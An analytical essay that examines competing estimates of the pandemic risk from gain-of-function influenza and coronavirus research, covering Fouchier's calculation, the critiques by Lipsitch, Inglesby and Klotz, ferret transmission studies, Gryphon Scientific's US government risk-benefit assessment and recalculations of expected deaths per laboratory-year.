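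Fouchier's broader suggestion, that virologists may have fewer accidents than bacteriologists, has slightly more support. Suppose again that a quarter of the work involved viruses, and that all the organisms were equally risky. There would be a 32% chance that none of the four BSL-3 infections were viral, but only about a 4% chance that none of the 11 reported infections were. Nobody has published the actual share of work that involved viruses, so this is weak evidence at most. The reply also lists accidental viral infections from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and cites a review that singled out the Netherlands for poor surveillance and reporting of laboratory infections.

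Fouchier also pointed to a decade of influenza transmission studies with no recorded infection. He later wrote that just over a handful of laboratories had done such work with bird flu. Six laboratories working for ten years would make 60 laboratory-years, and no infections in that time would be consistent with a rate as high as 5% per laboratory per year.

A second objection was that the vaccine and antiviral steps count the same protection twice. Many people who work with select agents already receive vaccines, and treatment after an exposure, so the 0.2% rate partly reflects infections that occurred despite these measures. The evidence on which organisms caused infections is mixed. CIDRAP's *395 mishaps at US labs risked releasing select agents* describes an earlier CDC count of seven infections, four with *Brucella*, two with *Francisella* and one with the fungus *Coccidioides*. No licensed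 US vaccine existed against any of them. But vaccines may explain why other organisms are missing from the list, and drugs are available after exposure to all three. The double counting is probably real but partial. Even removing both steps would raise Fouchier's estimate only 14-fold, a small part of the gap.

The reply also called the factor of 10 for containment "arbitrary", and said round numbers are a poor substitute for missing data when a mistake could be catastrophic. Fouchier had admitted that nobody had measured how well each precaution worked. He described 10 as a conservative minimum and hoped the government's assessment would provide better figures. Years later, *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, a project involving the World Health Organization, described gaps in the evidence for laboratory safety measures.

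But a factor of 1 is also an assumption, and a less plausible one. Sealed cabinets, paired work and extra training should prevent some infections, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed with taking "some account" of them but left impartial assessors to decide how much. Fouchier's point that an average rate overstates the risk at an unusually careful laboratory is therefore still valid. His staff's antibody levels also averaged about 25 times the level generally accepted as protective against seasonal flu, so 65% may understate how well the vaccine protects them against the strain it matches.

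These precautions don't help if the virus leaves the building by mistake. The reply cites three incidents at the CDC in 2014: the anthrax samples, the H5N1 shipment and a December mix-up of live and inactivated Ebola samples that may have exposed a technician. In each case, staff moved dangerous material out of high containment because they thought it was harmless. Recipients of such a sample may have no sealed cabinets, no vaccine and no reason to quarantine.

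Suppose that a laboratory has a one-in-a-million chance each year of infecting someone elsewhere through such a mistake, and that the infection has a 5% chance of spreading widely. That route alone would be over 1,600 times as likely to start an outbreak as all the routes in Fouchier's calculation combined.

In April 2015, Fouchier accepted some of the criticism in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (Fouchier, 2015). He agreed that the factor of 10 needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu subtypes, such as H7, and that biosafety measures cannot stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the lab. The accidents at the CDC did not persuade him, since they had infected nobody, and he did not say how he would account for mistaken shipments.

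### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the effects of several safeguards assumes they are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the others more likely to fail. If three independent safeguards each fail 1% of the time, all three fail together one time in a million. But if there is also a 1% chance of some event that defeats all three at once, such as a power cut or a mislabelled tube, the chance of total failure rises to about 1%, which is ten thousand times higher. Adding a fourth safeguard that the same event defeats would barely reduce that chance.

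Three of Fouchier's steps depend on the same thing, which is somebody noticing the exposure. A worker who doesn't know about an exposure won't take antivirals or go into quarantine, and will shed more virus than a treated one. Together those steps reduce the risk by a factor of 50,000 (5 × 100 × 100). If 10% of the exposures that could cause an infection go unnoticed, the reduction shrinks to about 10, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from that 10%. If only 1% go unnoticed, it is about 100. (Vaccination would still reduce shedding a little in both cases.)

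Fouchier thought an exposure was unlikely to go unnoticed because staff inspect the equipment and electronic systems monitor it. That may be true of a torn glove or a pressure failure. But the reply quotes a review of biosafety research, which found that investigators could not identify a direct cause for most laboratory-acquired infections, so the infected people often had no obvious exposure to report.

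A related problem arises from counting vaccination and antivirals twice, once for preventing infection and again for reducing shedding. If a worker becomes infected despite both, the vaccine may have worked badly in that worker or the strain may resist the drug, and either would also increase shedding. The second reduction should therefore be the effect in people who were infected despite the precautions, which is probably smaller than the effect in everyone who takes them.

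A rough recalculation keeps Fouchier's factors for containment, vaccination and transmissibility, drops the one for viral infections, and assumes that staff notice 90% of exposures. The risk per worker is then about 570 times lower than in the 2014 estimate, instead of 11 million times lower. For ten workers, using the 2014 death tolls, that gives 1 to 1,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year. The result is only an illustration, because the 90% is invented and the calculation leaves out mistaken shipments and theft. But it suggests that good precautions could reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds and still leave it far from negligible.

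Lipsitch and Inglesby also argued more generally, citing work by Toby Ord and colleagues, that when a model gives a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the model is wrong may be much larger than that probability. If there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's model is wrong and that the true risk is the lower 2014 figure of 1 in 10,000 per laboratory-year, the overall risk is at least 1 in a million, about 33,000 times his figure. This result depends on the 1%, which nobody can calculate, and a sceptic could apply similar reasoning to the 2014 model. But the overall risk can't be lower than a high estimate multiplied by the probability that the estimate is right. Someone who gives the 2014 model a 10% chance of being right still has to accept at least a tenth of its risk.

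Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, thought Fouchier's rate of one infection per million laboratory-years was too low, but calculated that even this rate gives 14 expected deaths per laboratory-year if each infection has a 10% chance of starting a pandemic that kills 140 million people. He commented that no ethics board would approve a study of human subjects with 14 potential deaths a year. Fouchier replied that Klotz had ignored his argument for a pandemic probability near 1 in 100,000, and that the death toll was out of line with past influenza pandemics. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after a worker is infected, where Fouchier makes his largest assumptions.

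### Ferret results, risk and benefit

Fouchier also argued that his viruses might not be very dangerous to people. They had adapted to ferrets, and adapting a virus to one host often weakens it in another, which is how researchers made several live vaccines. His viruses also spread less efficiently between ferrets than pandemic or seasonal flu does. He added that the 60% case-fatality ratio for H5N1 leaves out mild cases that nobody tested, and that no ferrets had died after catching the virus through the air.

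Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that only six ferrets had caught the engineered viruses through the air, so the true death rate in ferrets could be as high as 46%. When researchers put the virus directly into the windpipe, all six animals died, as did ferrets given natural H5N1. Another team had made an H7N1 virus transmissible between ferrets without making it less lethal. Influenza specialists had rejected the main analysis suggesting that many mild H5N1 infections had gone undetected. Fouchier was right that the human fatality ratio is unknown, but he did not offer an alternative figure.

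The critics also accused him of changing his story. In 2011 he had described his creation as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". If spread between ferrets is a poor guide to spread between people, as he now argued, the viruses are less dangerous, but the experiments are also less useful as a warning, which weakens the case for doing them.

They suppose, as an example, that 25% of the strains from such experiments are lethal and transmissible in people, and the rest are weakened. The risk then falls to a quarter of the original estimate, a level they still consider exceptionally high. But health officials who use the results to identify dangerous strains in nature would be wrong at least three times out of four, and would spend scarce resources on harmless viruses. They conclude that uncertainty about how well ferret results apply to people reduces the risk modestly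 but might cancel the public health benefit, or even reverse it.

That last step goes too far. A warning that is right a quarter of the time can be very valuable if only one natural strain in a thousand is dangerous and checking takes few resources. It is harmful only if the false alarms draw attention away from worse threats. CDC scientists had sent teams to Cambodia partly because H5N1 samples there carried changes seen in the ferret studies. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knew whether those strains were more dangerous than average, so nobody could say whether sending the teams was a good decision.

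Fouchier answered that animal experiments can add to basic knowledge even when the results don't transfer directly to people, as research on mice does in immunology. This supports his claim of scientific benefit better than his claim of surveillance benefit. The accusation of inconsistency matters little for his probability estimate, because reduced transmissibility accounts for only a factor of 2, but it matters more for his rejection of the death tolls.

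Later that year, *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* measured how well transmission between ferrets predicts transmission between people. Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues (2015) collected 240 estimates of the secondary attack rate, the chance that a susceptible individual becomes infected after contact with an infectious one. The human estimates came from households, and the ferret estimates from animals that shared a cage or only the air between neighbouring cages. Across ten influenza subtypes, average airborne spread between ferrets explained 66% of the variation in average spread between people. Spread between ferrets in the same cage was not a statistically significant predictor.

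Individual experiments were much less informative, because the largest used only 12 ferrets. To reliably classify a virus as capable of sustained spread in people, researchers would need eight ferrets even if every exposed animal caught it, and more than 30 if 80% did. The most transmissible H5N1 strains from the disputed experiments fell in the range typical of viruses that spread in people, but the results were too uncertain to classify them firmly. The same was true of the 1918 pandemic virus, which did spread in people. H7N9, a bird flu that does not spread easily between people, spread very efficiently between ferrets in some experiments, and even the pooled results from 42 ferrets were ambiguous.

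Lipsitch peer-reviewed the paper by Buhnerkempe and colleagues. The review published with it warned that even a good correlation between ferret data and human transmissibility could miss many dangerous strains and raise many false alarms. It suggested calling ferret data a "valuable but imperfect correlate," and the final paper uses that phrase.

In these results, viruses that spread well between ferrets are, on average, more likely to spread in people, which makes it hard to dismiss a virus as harmless to people on the grounds that it spread between ferrets and not humans. The results also support the critics' doubts about using a single experiment to predict a pandemic. But they aren't a direct test of Fouchier's claim about adaptation, because the main analysis excluded viruses that researchers had repeatedly passed from ferret to ferret beforehand.

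### The comparison with natural pandemics

Fouchier closed by arguing that natural influenza pandemics had occurred about every 30 years over the previous century, so the next one was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. He added that there had been no recorded release of an influenza virus in more than a century of research. That claim is disputed because some scientists attribute the 1977 H1N1 epidemic to a laboratory accident. Fouchier said that nobody knows what happened, that containment was limited then and that researchers were also testing flu strains on people. Whatever its origin, the epidemic is weak evidence about the accident rate in a modern high-containment laboratory.

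Fouchier's comparison holds for a single laboratory, even with his critics' figures. One natural pandemic every 30 years is a yearly chance of about 3.3%, roughly 30 to 300 times the 2014 estimate for one laboratory. But Klotz guessed that 30 laboratories might take part worldwide, a number Fouchier thought was much too high. At the upper 2014 rate, 30 laboratories would have a combined yearly chance of about 3%, nearly as high as the natural one.

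The natural risk also exists whether or not anyone does the research, so its size alone can't justify adding to it. Its size matters because research that makes natural pandemics even slightly less deadly could save many lives. If natural and laboratory pandemics killed the same number of people, a laboratory with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing one would have to prevent about 3% of the expected deaths from natural pandemics to break even. On Fouchier's figures, it would have to prevent only one in a billion of those deaths. He cited two papers on the benefits of the research but did not estimate how many deaths it would prevent.

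## The assessment the US government commissioned from Gryphon Scientific

Fouchier and his critics had both left some of their disputed numbers for an impartial assessment to settle. NIH had already hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in Takoma Park, Maryland, to carry one out. The contract, awarded in March 2015, was worth $1.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The study took eight months, and the draft report, dated 8 December 2015, was 1,001 pages long.

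### What the NSABB asked for

The NSABB unanimously approved its instructions for the study on 5 May 2015, two months after NIH awarded the contract. In its *Framework for Conducting Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), the board chose seasonal influenza, the bird flus H5N1 and H7N9, SARS and MERS for assessment. For each, it asked Gryphon to consider experiments that might make the virus grow to higher concentrations, cause worse disease, spread better between mammals, evade immunity, or resist drugs and other countermeasures.

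Besides accidents and theft, the board's list of risks covered the misuse of published results, the spread of the research to more laboratories, harm to farm animals, economic damage and the loss of public trust in science. The board also asked about the risks of not doing the research and whether safer experiments could give similar answers.

The board wanted Gryphon to give the probability and describe the consequences of everything that could go wrong, using numbers where feasible and ranges to show how confident the assessors were. It did not insist on an absolute figure for the research as a whole. It said that Gryphon should not leave out a relevant issue just because good data were lacking, and should try to express risks and benefits in the same terms.

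Gryphon did not fully meet either of those last two requests. In September, Casagrande, Meyer and Berger (2015) told the board in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* where the study would depart from the framework. They had dropped the risks to agriculture and the economy, partly because too little was known about how new strains would behave in poultry and pigs. They would not consider how US policy might affect research in other countries. The benefit assessment would be largely qualitative, describing the obstacles to each benefit instead of giving its probability.

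### From a slip to an infection

Gryphon used the same three factors as the earlier estimates: the chance of an infection outside containment, the chance that the outbreak escapes local control, and the harm if it does. Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier had estimated the first factor from records of past infections. Gryphon tried to calculate it from individual mistakes, such as an overfilled tube or a torn glove.

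The study's staff took measurements from the scientific literature where they could and filled the gaps with interviews. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), a summary for the NSABB's January meeting, lists some of the questions they asked, such as how often laboratories run ferret experiments and how many animals they infect. The staff interviewed only researchers about such details because nobody else knows them.

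Gryphon then drew what it called a fault tree for each type of accident. Each diagram starts with a mishap and branches at every safeguard, depending on whether it works or fails. The accidents included animal bites, needle injuries, spills, earthquakes, shipping errors and samples that staff wrongly believed were inactivated. Fouchier's calculation had left out the last two.

The tree for a leaking centrifuge tube shows how the method works. It appears in Gryphon Scientific's *Supplemental Information* (2024), an archived technical annex to the assessment.

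1. Researchers said in interviews that a laboratory runs a centrifuge between 125 and 1,250 times a year.
2. On each run, there is a 0.5% to 10% chance that a worker has used the wrong tube or overfilled it, so that it leaks.
3. A sealed cup should contain the leak, and the worker should open the cup inside a safety cabinet. Each of these precautions has a 0.05% to 5% chance of failing through human error.
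4. At BSL-3, the worker should also be wearing a respirator, which lets through between 0.02% and 4% of the airborne virus. At BSL-2, the model assumes no respirator.
5. Separate branches follow virus on the worker's gloves, which can reach the hands and then the face.

At each branch, the model multiplies the amount of virus by a "reduction factor". A factor of 1 leaves the amount unchanged, and a factor of 0 means no virus gets through. The amount left after the last branch is the worker's exposure, which determines the chance of infection.

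Most of the inputs are ranges, and the quality of the evidence for them varies a lot. The failure rate for air filters is known to within a few tenths of a percentage point, because an Australian animal health laboratory kept records on 511 filters for 13 years. For ventilation fans, Gryphon had one source from nuclear power stations and another from fusion research, and the yearly failure rates they gave differed by a factor of about 1,500. No data existed on how often workers notice a small splash on a glove, so Gryphon made an "educated" estimate that they miss it 50% to 95% of the time.

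Gryphon's treatment of gloves is relevant to the argument about whether Fouchier's safeguards were independent. Staff wear two pairs, and Gryphon found no data on whether the second pair tends to fail when the first does. The chance of both failing could be as low as 0.05% if the failures are independent, or as high as 32% if both pairs always fail together. Gryphon allowed for the whole range but treated 0.6% as the most likely value, which assumes independence.

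Gryphon used Monte Carlo sampling to combine the many ranges. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the result using the tree and records it, then repeats the process many times. The spread of the results shows how much the uncertainty in the inputs affects the estimate.

The results also depend on how the computer picks those values. Virus concentration, for instance, is a key input and ranged from 100 to 100 million units per millilitre. Gryphon made every order of magnitude in that range equally likely, because researchers often work with dilutions. That is a sensible choice, but it gives a median of 100,000, which is 500 times lower than the 50 million that would result if every concentration were equally likely.

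The most important inputs, the rates of human error, were also among the worst supported. Equipment fails much less often than people fail to use it properly. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, a second presentation with the same title, Casagrande (2016) told a National Academies meeting in February that almost no data on human error came from biology laboratories. Except for animal bites, Gryphon used error rates from other industries.

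Multiplying the number of centrifuge runs by the error rate gives anywhere from about one leak every 19 months, using the lowest values, to 125 leaks a year, using the highest. Gryphon also made several deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that a worker breathes in air from the entire leak if any part of the containment fails. Casagrande said the lack of data on human error had prevented a rigorous assessment of absolute risk, and the company's staff later argued for new research to fill the gaps.

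### Which infections are most likely

Mistakes in the assumed rates of human error affect the estimates for every virus, so they largely cancel when one estimate is divided by another. Gryphon therefore expressed the chance of an infection from work with each virus as a multiple of the chance for seasonal influenza.

| Virus | Containment | Relative chance of infection | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
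| Seasonal influenza | BSL-2 | 1 (by definition) | |
| Pandemic influenza | BSL-3 | 0.10 | 0.07–0.15 |
| Avian influenza | BSL-3 | 0.43 | 0.21–0.90 |
| SARS | BSL-3 | 0.03 | 0.02–0.04 |
| MERS | BSL-3 | 0.01 | 0.006–0.02 |

The last column gives the range containing the middle 90% of the Monte Carlo results. Most of these ranges span a factor of only two or three, although many of the inputs span a factor of 20 or 100. This is strong evidence that the shared uncertainties cancel. But the ranges only cover uncertainty that Gryphon put into the model, so a type of accident missing from the trees would not widen them.

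The figure for avian influenza is high because infections of wild birds make up most of it. The model's allowance for the consequences of these infections was crude. If a strain could spread among birds but not people, Casagrande and colleagues planned to assume an outbreak with 0 to 1,000 human cases and a case-fatality ratio of 0% to 50%, with every value in each range equally likely. These assumptions give an average of 125 deaths.

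The table compares laboratories as well as viruses, since only seasonal influenza is handled at BSL-2. Gryphon attributed the benefit of BSL-3 mostly to respirators. A respirator that works properly cuts the dose at least 25-fold, but a worker who wears even a perfect one wrongly 5% of the time still receives 5% of the exposure, so the average dose can't fall more than 20-fold.

The ability to grow to higher concentrations than natural strains reach was the only trait in the framework that made an infection significantly more likely. The other traits affected what happened after someone had caught the virus.

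### From an infection to a pandemic

Gryphon modeled the early days of an outbreak as a branching process, in which each infected person infects a random number of others, with an average of R0. Another parameter, *k*, describes how much that number varies from person to person. When *k* is low, as with SARS and MERS, most cases infect nobody and a few infect a great many. Influenza has a higher *k*, so its spread is more even.

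Variation makes an outbreak more likely to die out. If R0 is 1.5 and nobody intervenes, the usual version of this model gives an outbreak that starts with a single case a 67% chance of dying out when *k* is 1, and a 93% chance when *k* is 0.1. Each case infects the same number of people on average, but when *k* is 0.1 the outbreak depends on the virus reaching one of the few people who will spread it widely.

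Gryphon adapted its model from the work of James Lloyd-Smith, an epidemic modeller at the University of California, Los Angeles. It modelled laboratory workers and the public separately, because laboratories monitor their staff's health and have procedures for isolating them.

For outbreaks that escaped local control, Gryphon switched to an SEIR model, which divides the population into susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered people and calculates how many move from one group to the next over time. The US health department had built the model to plan for influenza in the United States, and Gryphon ran it for several regions of the world with local data on age, household size and vaccination. To check the model, Gryphon used it to estimate deaths from seasonal flu. The best guess was 40,000, which Casagrande and colleagues said agreed with historical data, but there was no similar check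 for a severe pandemic.

*A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) quotes the draft's estimates that about 2% of laboratory infections with seasonal influenza would start a local outbreak and about 20% of those outbreaks would lead to a pandemic. Together, these figures give a 0.4% chance that one infected worker starts a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby had used 5% to 60%, which is 12 to 150 times higher, but their figure was for a new strain to which nobody is immune, whereas most people have some immunity to seasonal flu.

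The models also showed that the same change can matter a great deal in one virus and hardly at all in another:

- **Avian influenza:** Natural strains spread too poorly between people to cause a pandemic. Raising R0 above 1 vastly increases the risk, and no other change increases it. A deadlier H5N1 that still cannot spread is no more likely to start a pandemic, and adaptation to mammals, on its own, makes an outbreak less likely.
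- **SARS and MERS:** Natural strains have little chance of causing a pandemic because public health measures can stop them. SARS would need only a modest increase in transmissibility to become a serious pandemic risk, and MERS would need a large one.
- **Seasonal influenza:** Higher transmissibility, evasion of existing immunity and greater lethality all raise the risk.
- **Pandemic influenza:** In the draft, only drug resistance raised the risk significantly, and only in wealthy countries, which have stockpiles of antiviral drugs to lose the use of.

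### The comparison with the 1918 virus

Gryphon used the wild-type strain, the virus as it occurs in nature, as its baseline. This fits the policy question because many proposed alternatives to gain-of-function experiments use wild-type viruses and have risks of their own.

Casagrande showed how to use the results for a particular experiment. A reviewer identifies the strain, decides which of its properties the experiment could change, looks up how each change would affect the chance of escape from local control and the number of global deaths, and multiplies the two effects. If an experiment could make a recent seasonal strain unrecognisable to people's immune systems, the chance of escape rises 2- to 3-fold and deaths rise about 10-fold, so the risk is 20 to 30 times that of the original strain. If an experiment could give the mild 2009 pandemic virus the lethality of the 1918 virus, the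 chance of escape stays the same but deaths rise by several orders of magnitude.

Moving an experiment to a safer laboratory can offset part of such an increase. If BSL-3 accounts for the whole tenfold difference between seasonal and pandemic influenza in Gryphon's table, moving the immune-evading strain from BSL-2 to BSL-3 would leave it two or three times as risky as ordinary seasonal flu at BSL-2.

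Gryphon also needed a fixed point of comparison to judge whether an increase was large. It chose the 1918 influenza virus, which it considered a reasonable benchmark for the "maximum allowable risk" because few people were proposing to stop research on the natural strain.

The draft's main finding was that an influenza strain as transmissible as a pandemic virus, with a case-fatality ratio of 5% or more, would pose a greater pandemic risk than any wild-type strain so far identified. Every other combination of traits that researchers were likely to produce, including more transmissible versions of SARS and MERS, was less risky than the 1918 virus.

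The 5% threshold follows almost directly from the choice of benchmark. Casagrande gave the case-fatality ratio for 1918 influenza as up to 5%, and deaths in Gryphon's model rise in proportion to that ratio. A virus that spreads as well as the worst natural strain and has a higher case-fatality ratio must therefore cause more deaths in the model.

The result still narrowed the debate to the kind of virus that the H5N1 ferret experiments might have produced. A modified strain that spread like pandemic flu would reach the 5% threshold if it kept a twelfth of the 60% case-fatality ratio recorded for natural H5N1.

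Gryphon could not say whether the existing ferret strains were already transmissible enough to be dangerous in humans. Casagrande told the NSABB that a given increase in spread between caged ferrets could not be translated into a particular R0 in a human city. The assessment therefore identified the most dangerous combination of traits, but not which experiments would produce it.

By February the benchmark had also changed. People who caught the 2009 pandemic virus have some protection against the 1918 strain, so Gryphon lowered its estimate of how well the 1918 virus would spread today. The riskiest wild-type strain was now the 1957 pandemic's H2N2 virus, which few people are immune to.

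| | 1918 virus, today | 1957 virus, today |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | about 1.2 | probably 1.7 |
| Case-fatality ratio | up to 5% | 0.35% |

Casagrande said the 1957 virus would now cause over 100 times as many cases as the 1918 virus and be about a tenth as deadly, which implies at least ten times as many deaths. The difference in R0 alone doesn't explain the gap in cases. In a simple epidemic model with no response, a virus with an R0 of 1.7 infects about 69% of people, roughly twice the 31% infected by one with an R0 of 1.2. Presumably most of the gap comes from control measures, which can stop the less transmissible virus but only slow the other. If so, the ranking of the two viruses depends on how well governments respond.

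Under the new benchmark, a modified strain that spreads as well as the 1957 virus exceeds the worst natural risk if it kills more than 0.35% of its victims, instead of 5%. The threshold fell even though none of the modified strains had become more dangerous between January and February. The riskiest strain in the revised analysis was a 1918 virus that could evade people's immunity or otherwise spread better.

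Casagrande agreed that any particular strain was an arbitrary comparator, and thought policymakers needed an agreed limit on risk for each level of containment, regardless of the virus or experiment. Without one, they couldn't say whether a tenfold or even a hundredfold increase in risk was a reason to refuse funding, especially if colleagues nearby were working on a more dangerous natural strain. A relative figure could show that a modified virus needed stricter precautions than its parent, but not whether the work was worth the risk. Casagrande thought an absolute estimate couldn't show that either until people agreed on how much risk was acceptable.

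### The passage on absolute risk

The draft did include one calculation of absolute risk, in a section that Klotz quotes at length. Gryphon considered about 100 laboratories over 20 years, most of them BSL-2 and working on seasonal influenza. The team knew of no laboratory-acquired infection at any of them, and said that either none had happened or the reports were not available. It then assumed that three unrecorded infections had happened.

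The calculation has three steps:

- Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is a rate of 0.15% per laboratory per year.
- Across 100 laboratories, that makes 0.15 infections a year, or one every 6.7 years.
- If each infection has a 0.4% chance of starting a pandemic, the yearly chance is 0.06%, or one pandemic in about 1,700 years.

Gryphon reported a range of 750 to 5,000 years. With three infections, those limits correspond to a 0.13% to 0.9% chance that an infection starts a pandemic.

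Press coverage of the assessment included a much more alarming figure of one laboratory infection every 3 to 8.5 years. This is compatible with Gryphon's range, because the press figure appears to be for infections, while Gryphon's range is for pandemics. One infection every 6.7 years falls within the press range, and only about one infection in 250 causes a pandemic.

Gryphon's assumption of three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years matches the 95% upper limit that the rule of three gives when no infections are observed in that time. If the record of no infections is accurate, the estimate is therefore pessimistic. If laboratories have missed or failed to report infections, the rule no longer applies and the true number could be higher. Gryphon considered a range of zero to ten infections. With ten, the same calculation gives one pandemic every 500 years.

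For a single laboratory, the result is about one pandemic in 167,000 years. That yearly probability is 17 to 170 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's 0.01% to 0.1%. Almost all of the difference comes from the chance that an infection spreads, because the infection rates are similar, at 0.15% here and 0.2% in their estimate.

These odds are for ordinary seasonal flu, but most of the dispute was about something more dangerous. Multiplying the odds by Gryphon's ratios gives an estimate for a more dangerous strain. For a BSL-2 laboratory working on the immune-evading seasonal strain, the chance of a pandemic would be 2 to 3 times higher, or one in about 56,000 to 83,000 a year, and the pandemic would kill about ten times as many people. This estimate is only as reliable as the assumed three infections, but it shows that a single baseline rate is enough to turn a relative assessment into an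 absolute one.

Gryphon was reluctant to rely on that baseline. The draft described the historical infection rate as a "weak estimate", and the conclusions Casagrande presented in January and February omitted the figure of 750 to 5,000 years.

### Theft, sabotage and published methods

Gryphon split deliberate harm into two parts: attacks on or thefts from laboratories, and the misuse of published research. It called its study of the first part "semi-quantitative" because it calculated what an attack might do but not how likely one was.

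The team began with a list of past incidents involving groups such as terrorists, criminals, foreign intelligence services and disgruntled employees. After reviewing laboratories' security rules, it chose the threats that seemed plausible and matched each one to an accident with a similar result. For instance, it treated a theft that secretly exposes the public as an infection in the community. Gryphon could then use the same outbreak models for both, because once a disease is spreading, it makes little difference how the first person caught it.

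Secrecy does affect whether an outbreak starts. An infected laboratory worker may be under health surveillance and have instructions to isolate, but a member of the public who doesn't know about the exposure has neither and is much more likely to start an outbreak. Casagrande reported that if someone covertly infected a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would equal that from all laboratory accidents.

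That figure is a break-even point, not a forecast. If it is based on the accident rate in the absolute-risk passage, one infection every 6.7 years, then a covert infection of a member of the public is 7.5 to 30 times as dangerous as the infection of a worker. If 2% of infected workers start a local outbreak, 15% to 60% of covertly infected members of the public would. A fifth of those outbreaks would become pandemics, so each covert infection would have a 3% to 12% chance of causing one. That range overlaps with the lower part of Lipsitch and Inglesby's 5% to 60%.

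On this reading, much of the gap between the two studies depends on whether laboratories notice and isolate infected workers in time. Fouchier's estimate also depended on this. Anyone who doubts that laboratories will notice infections should treat some infected workers like infected members of the public and use a probability well above 0.4%.

Casagrande argued that thefts and similar incidents had happened often enough for security to deserve as much attention as safety. Most of these incidents did not involve pandemic viruses, so they give more reason to take the threat seriously than to accept any particular probability.

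To assess the risk from published research, Gryphon asked whether a result would help someone cause harm and whether the method was already public. If the method was public, Gryphon counted the risk as already incurred. It concluded that little information risk remained for influenza, but that the remaining risk for coronaviruses was significant, although a lack of suitable laboratory models held back the research. This approach is reasonable for deciding whether one more paper matters. Gryphon did consider how simple methods were, but its approach gives less weight to the possibility that later papers make a known method easier or more reliable.

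The team also studied how research spreads between laboratories, since each additional laboratory adds to the total risk. It estimated that about 40 US groups were able to do gain-of-function work and interested in doing it. In three case studies of earlier virology discoveries, one line of research barely spread, while the most popular reached about 30 groups in the United States and 70 worldwide. When a funding agency approves the first experiment of a new type, the eventual total risk may be dozens of times the risk from the first laboratory.

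### The benefit assessment

Gryphon collected the arguments for and against gain-of-function research from the published debate, contacted the people who had made them, and tried to confirm or refute each one. It also interviewed virologists, vaccine developers and people who monitor influenza. It was looking for benefits that other methods could not provide, or could provide only more slowly or less well.

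Gryphon started from a public health problem and worked back to the experiments. In a pandemic, for example, vaccines arrive at least six months late. Several things might help, including adjuvants (ingredients that allow a smaller dose), new types of vaccine, and vaccine viruses that grow faster in eggs or cells. Gain-of-function experiments contribute directly to the last of these. Gryphon then compared the options and listed the obstacles to each, such as whether regulators would license a modified vaccine virus.

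Gryphon found the strongest case for experiments that help vaccine viruses grow. It judged them "uniquely critical" for producing enough effective influenza vaccine, and the only way to improve production in the near term. Research on resistance to new drugs was also essential, because developers need it to get those drugs approved. For coronaviruses, researchers had to adapt the viruses to laboratory animals before they could study the disease properly or test treatments.

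The dispute had started over experiments that made animal flu viruses more transmissible, and the benefits of these were harder to determine. Casagrande said the results informed decisions about which vaccines to prepare in advance, but that other kinds of data contributed more. Gain-of-function data was most useful when a virus had just emerged and little else was known about it. A month later, Casagrande included transmissibility studies in a list of influenza research with "critical benefits", which sounds considerably more favourable.

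In the assessment, higher growth was the only trait that made laboratory infections significantly more likely, and also the trait with the clearest benefit. The benefit came mainly from improving strains that grew poorly, while the extra risk came from viruses that grew better than any natural strain, which researchers had little need for and might not be able to make. A policy could therefore allow the useful work and exclude most of the added risk.

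In most other cases, the risks and benefits were harder to compare. Gryphon expressed an experiment's risk as a multiple of the risk from a natural strain, but described its benefit in words, with a list of obstacles. The NSABB had wanted both in the same terms where possible, and these two can't be subtracted from each other. Expressing the benefit of faster vaccine production in a common unit, such as lives saved per year, would have required Gryphon to estimate how many weeks sooner a vaccine would arrive, how many deaths each week would prevent, and how likely regulators were to approve the modified strains.

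## Objections to the Gryphon assessment

Gryphon's draft did not estimate the expected deaths from the most disputed experiments, but it contained most of the numbers needed to do so. On 30 December 2015, three weeks after the date on the draft, Lynn Klotz calculated 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory-year for bird flu that researchers had modified to spread through the air between mammals.

### Klotz's recalculation

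Klotz accepted Gryphon's numbers "for the sake of argument" and multiplied them:

- Three assumed infections in 2,000 laboratory-years give a seasonal flu laboratory a 0.15% chance of an infection each year.
- Gryphon's factor for SARS work, 0.03, lowers this to 0.0045%.
- A 0.4% chance that an infection starts a pandemic gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ pandemics per laboratory-year.
- If the pandemic infects 25% of 7.3 billion people and kills 5% of them, about 90 million die.

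Klotz disliked return periods because they "can fool you into thinking something is safe". A yearly probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ is a return period of about 5.6 million years, but 90 million deaths spread over that time still average 16 a year. He also miscalculated one return period. For ten laboratories working for ten years, he gave a combined pandemic risk of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ and a return period of 55,600 years. That risk covers a decade, so the correct return period for ten laboratories is 556,000 years. The error does not affect his death figures.

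Klotz repeated his argument that no ethics board would approve a study with so many expected deaths. Marc Lipsitch agreed, and thought a small chance of catastrophe should count even more heavily against the work. The comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because 16.4 expected deaths a year, spread over the world's population, is a risk of about one in 445 million per person, and ethics boards accept far larger risks to volunteers. The better objection is that nobody outside the laboratory has volunteered, and that the deaths would all come at once.

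The result is sensitive to several of the inputs. The table changes one at a time.

| Change to the calculation | Expected deaths per laboratory-year |
|---|---|
| None | 16.4 |
| Case-fatality ratio of 0.35%, as in Gryphon's figure for the 1957 virus | 1.1 |
| Gryphon's infection factor for pandemic influenza (0.10) | 55 |
| A 5% chance that an infection starts a pandemic, the lowest 2014 figure | 205 |
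| The select-agent infection rate of 0.2% a year | 730 |
| Klotz's proposed 50-fold correction | 820 |

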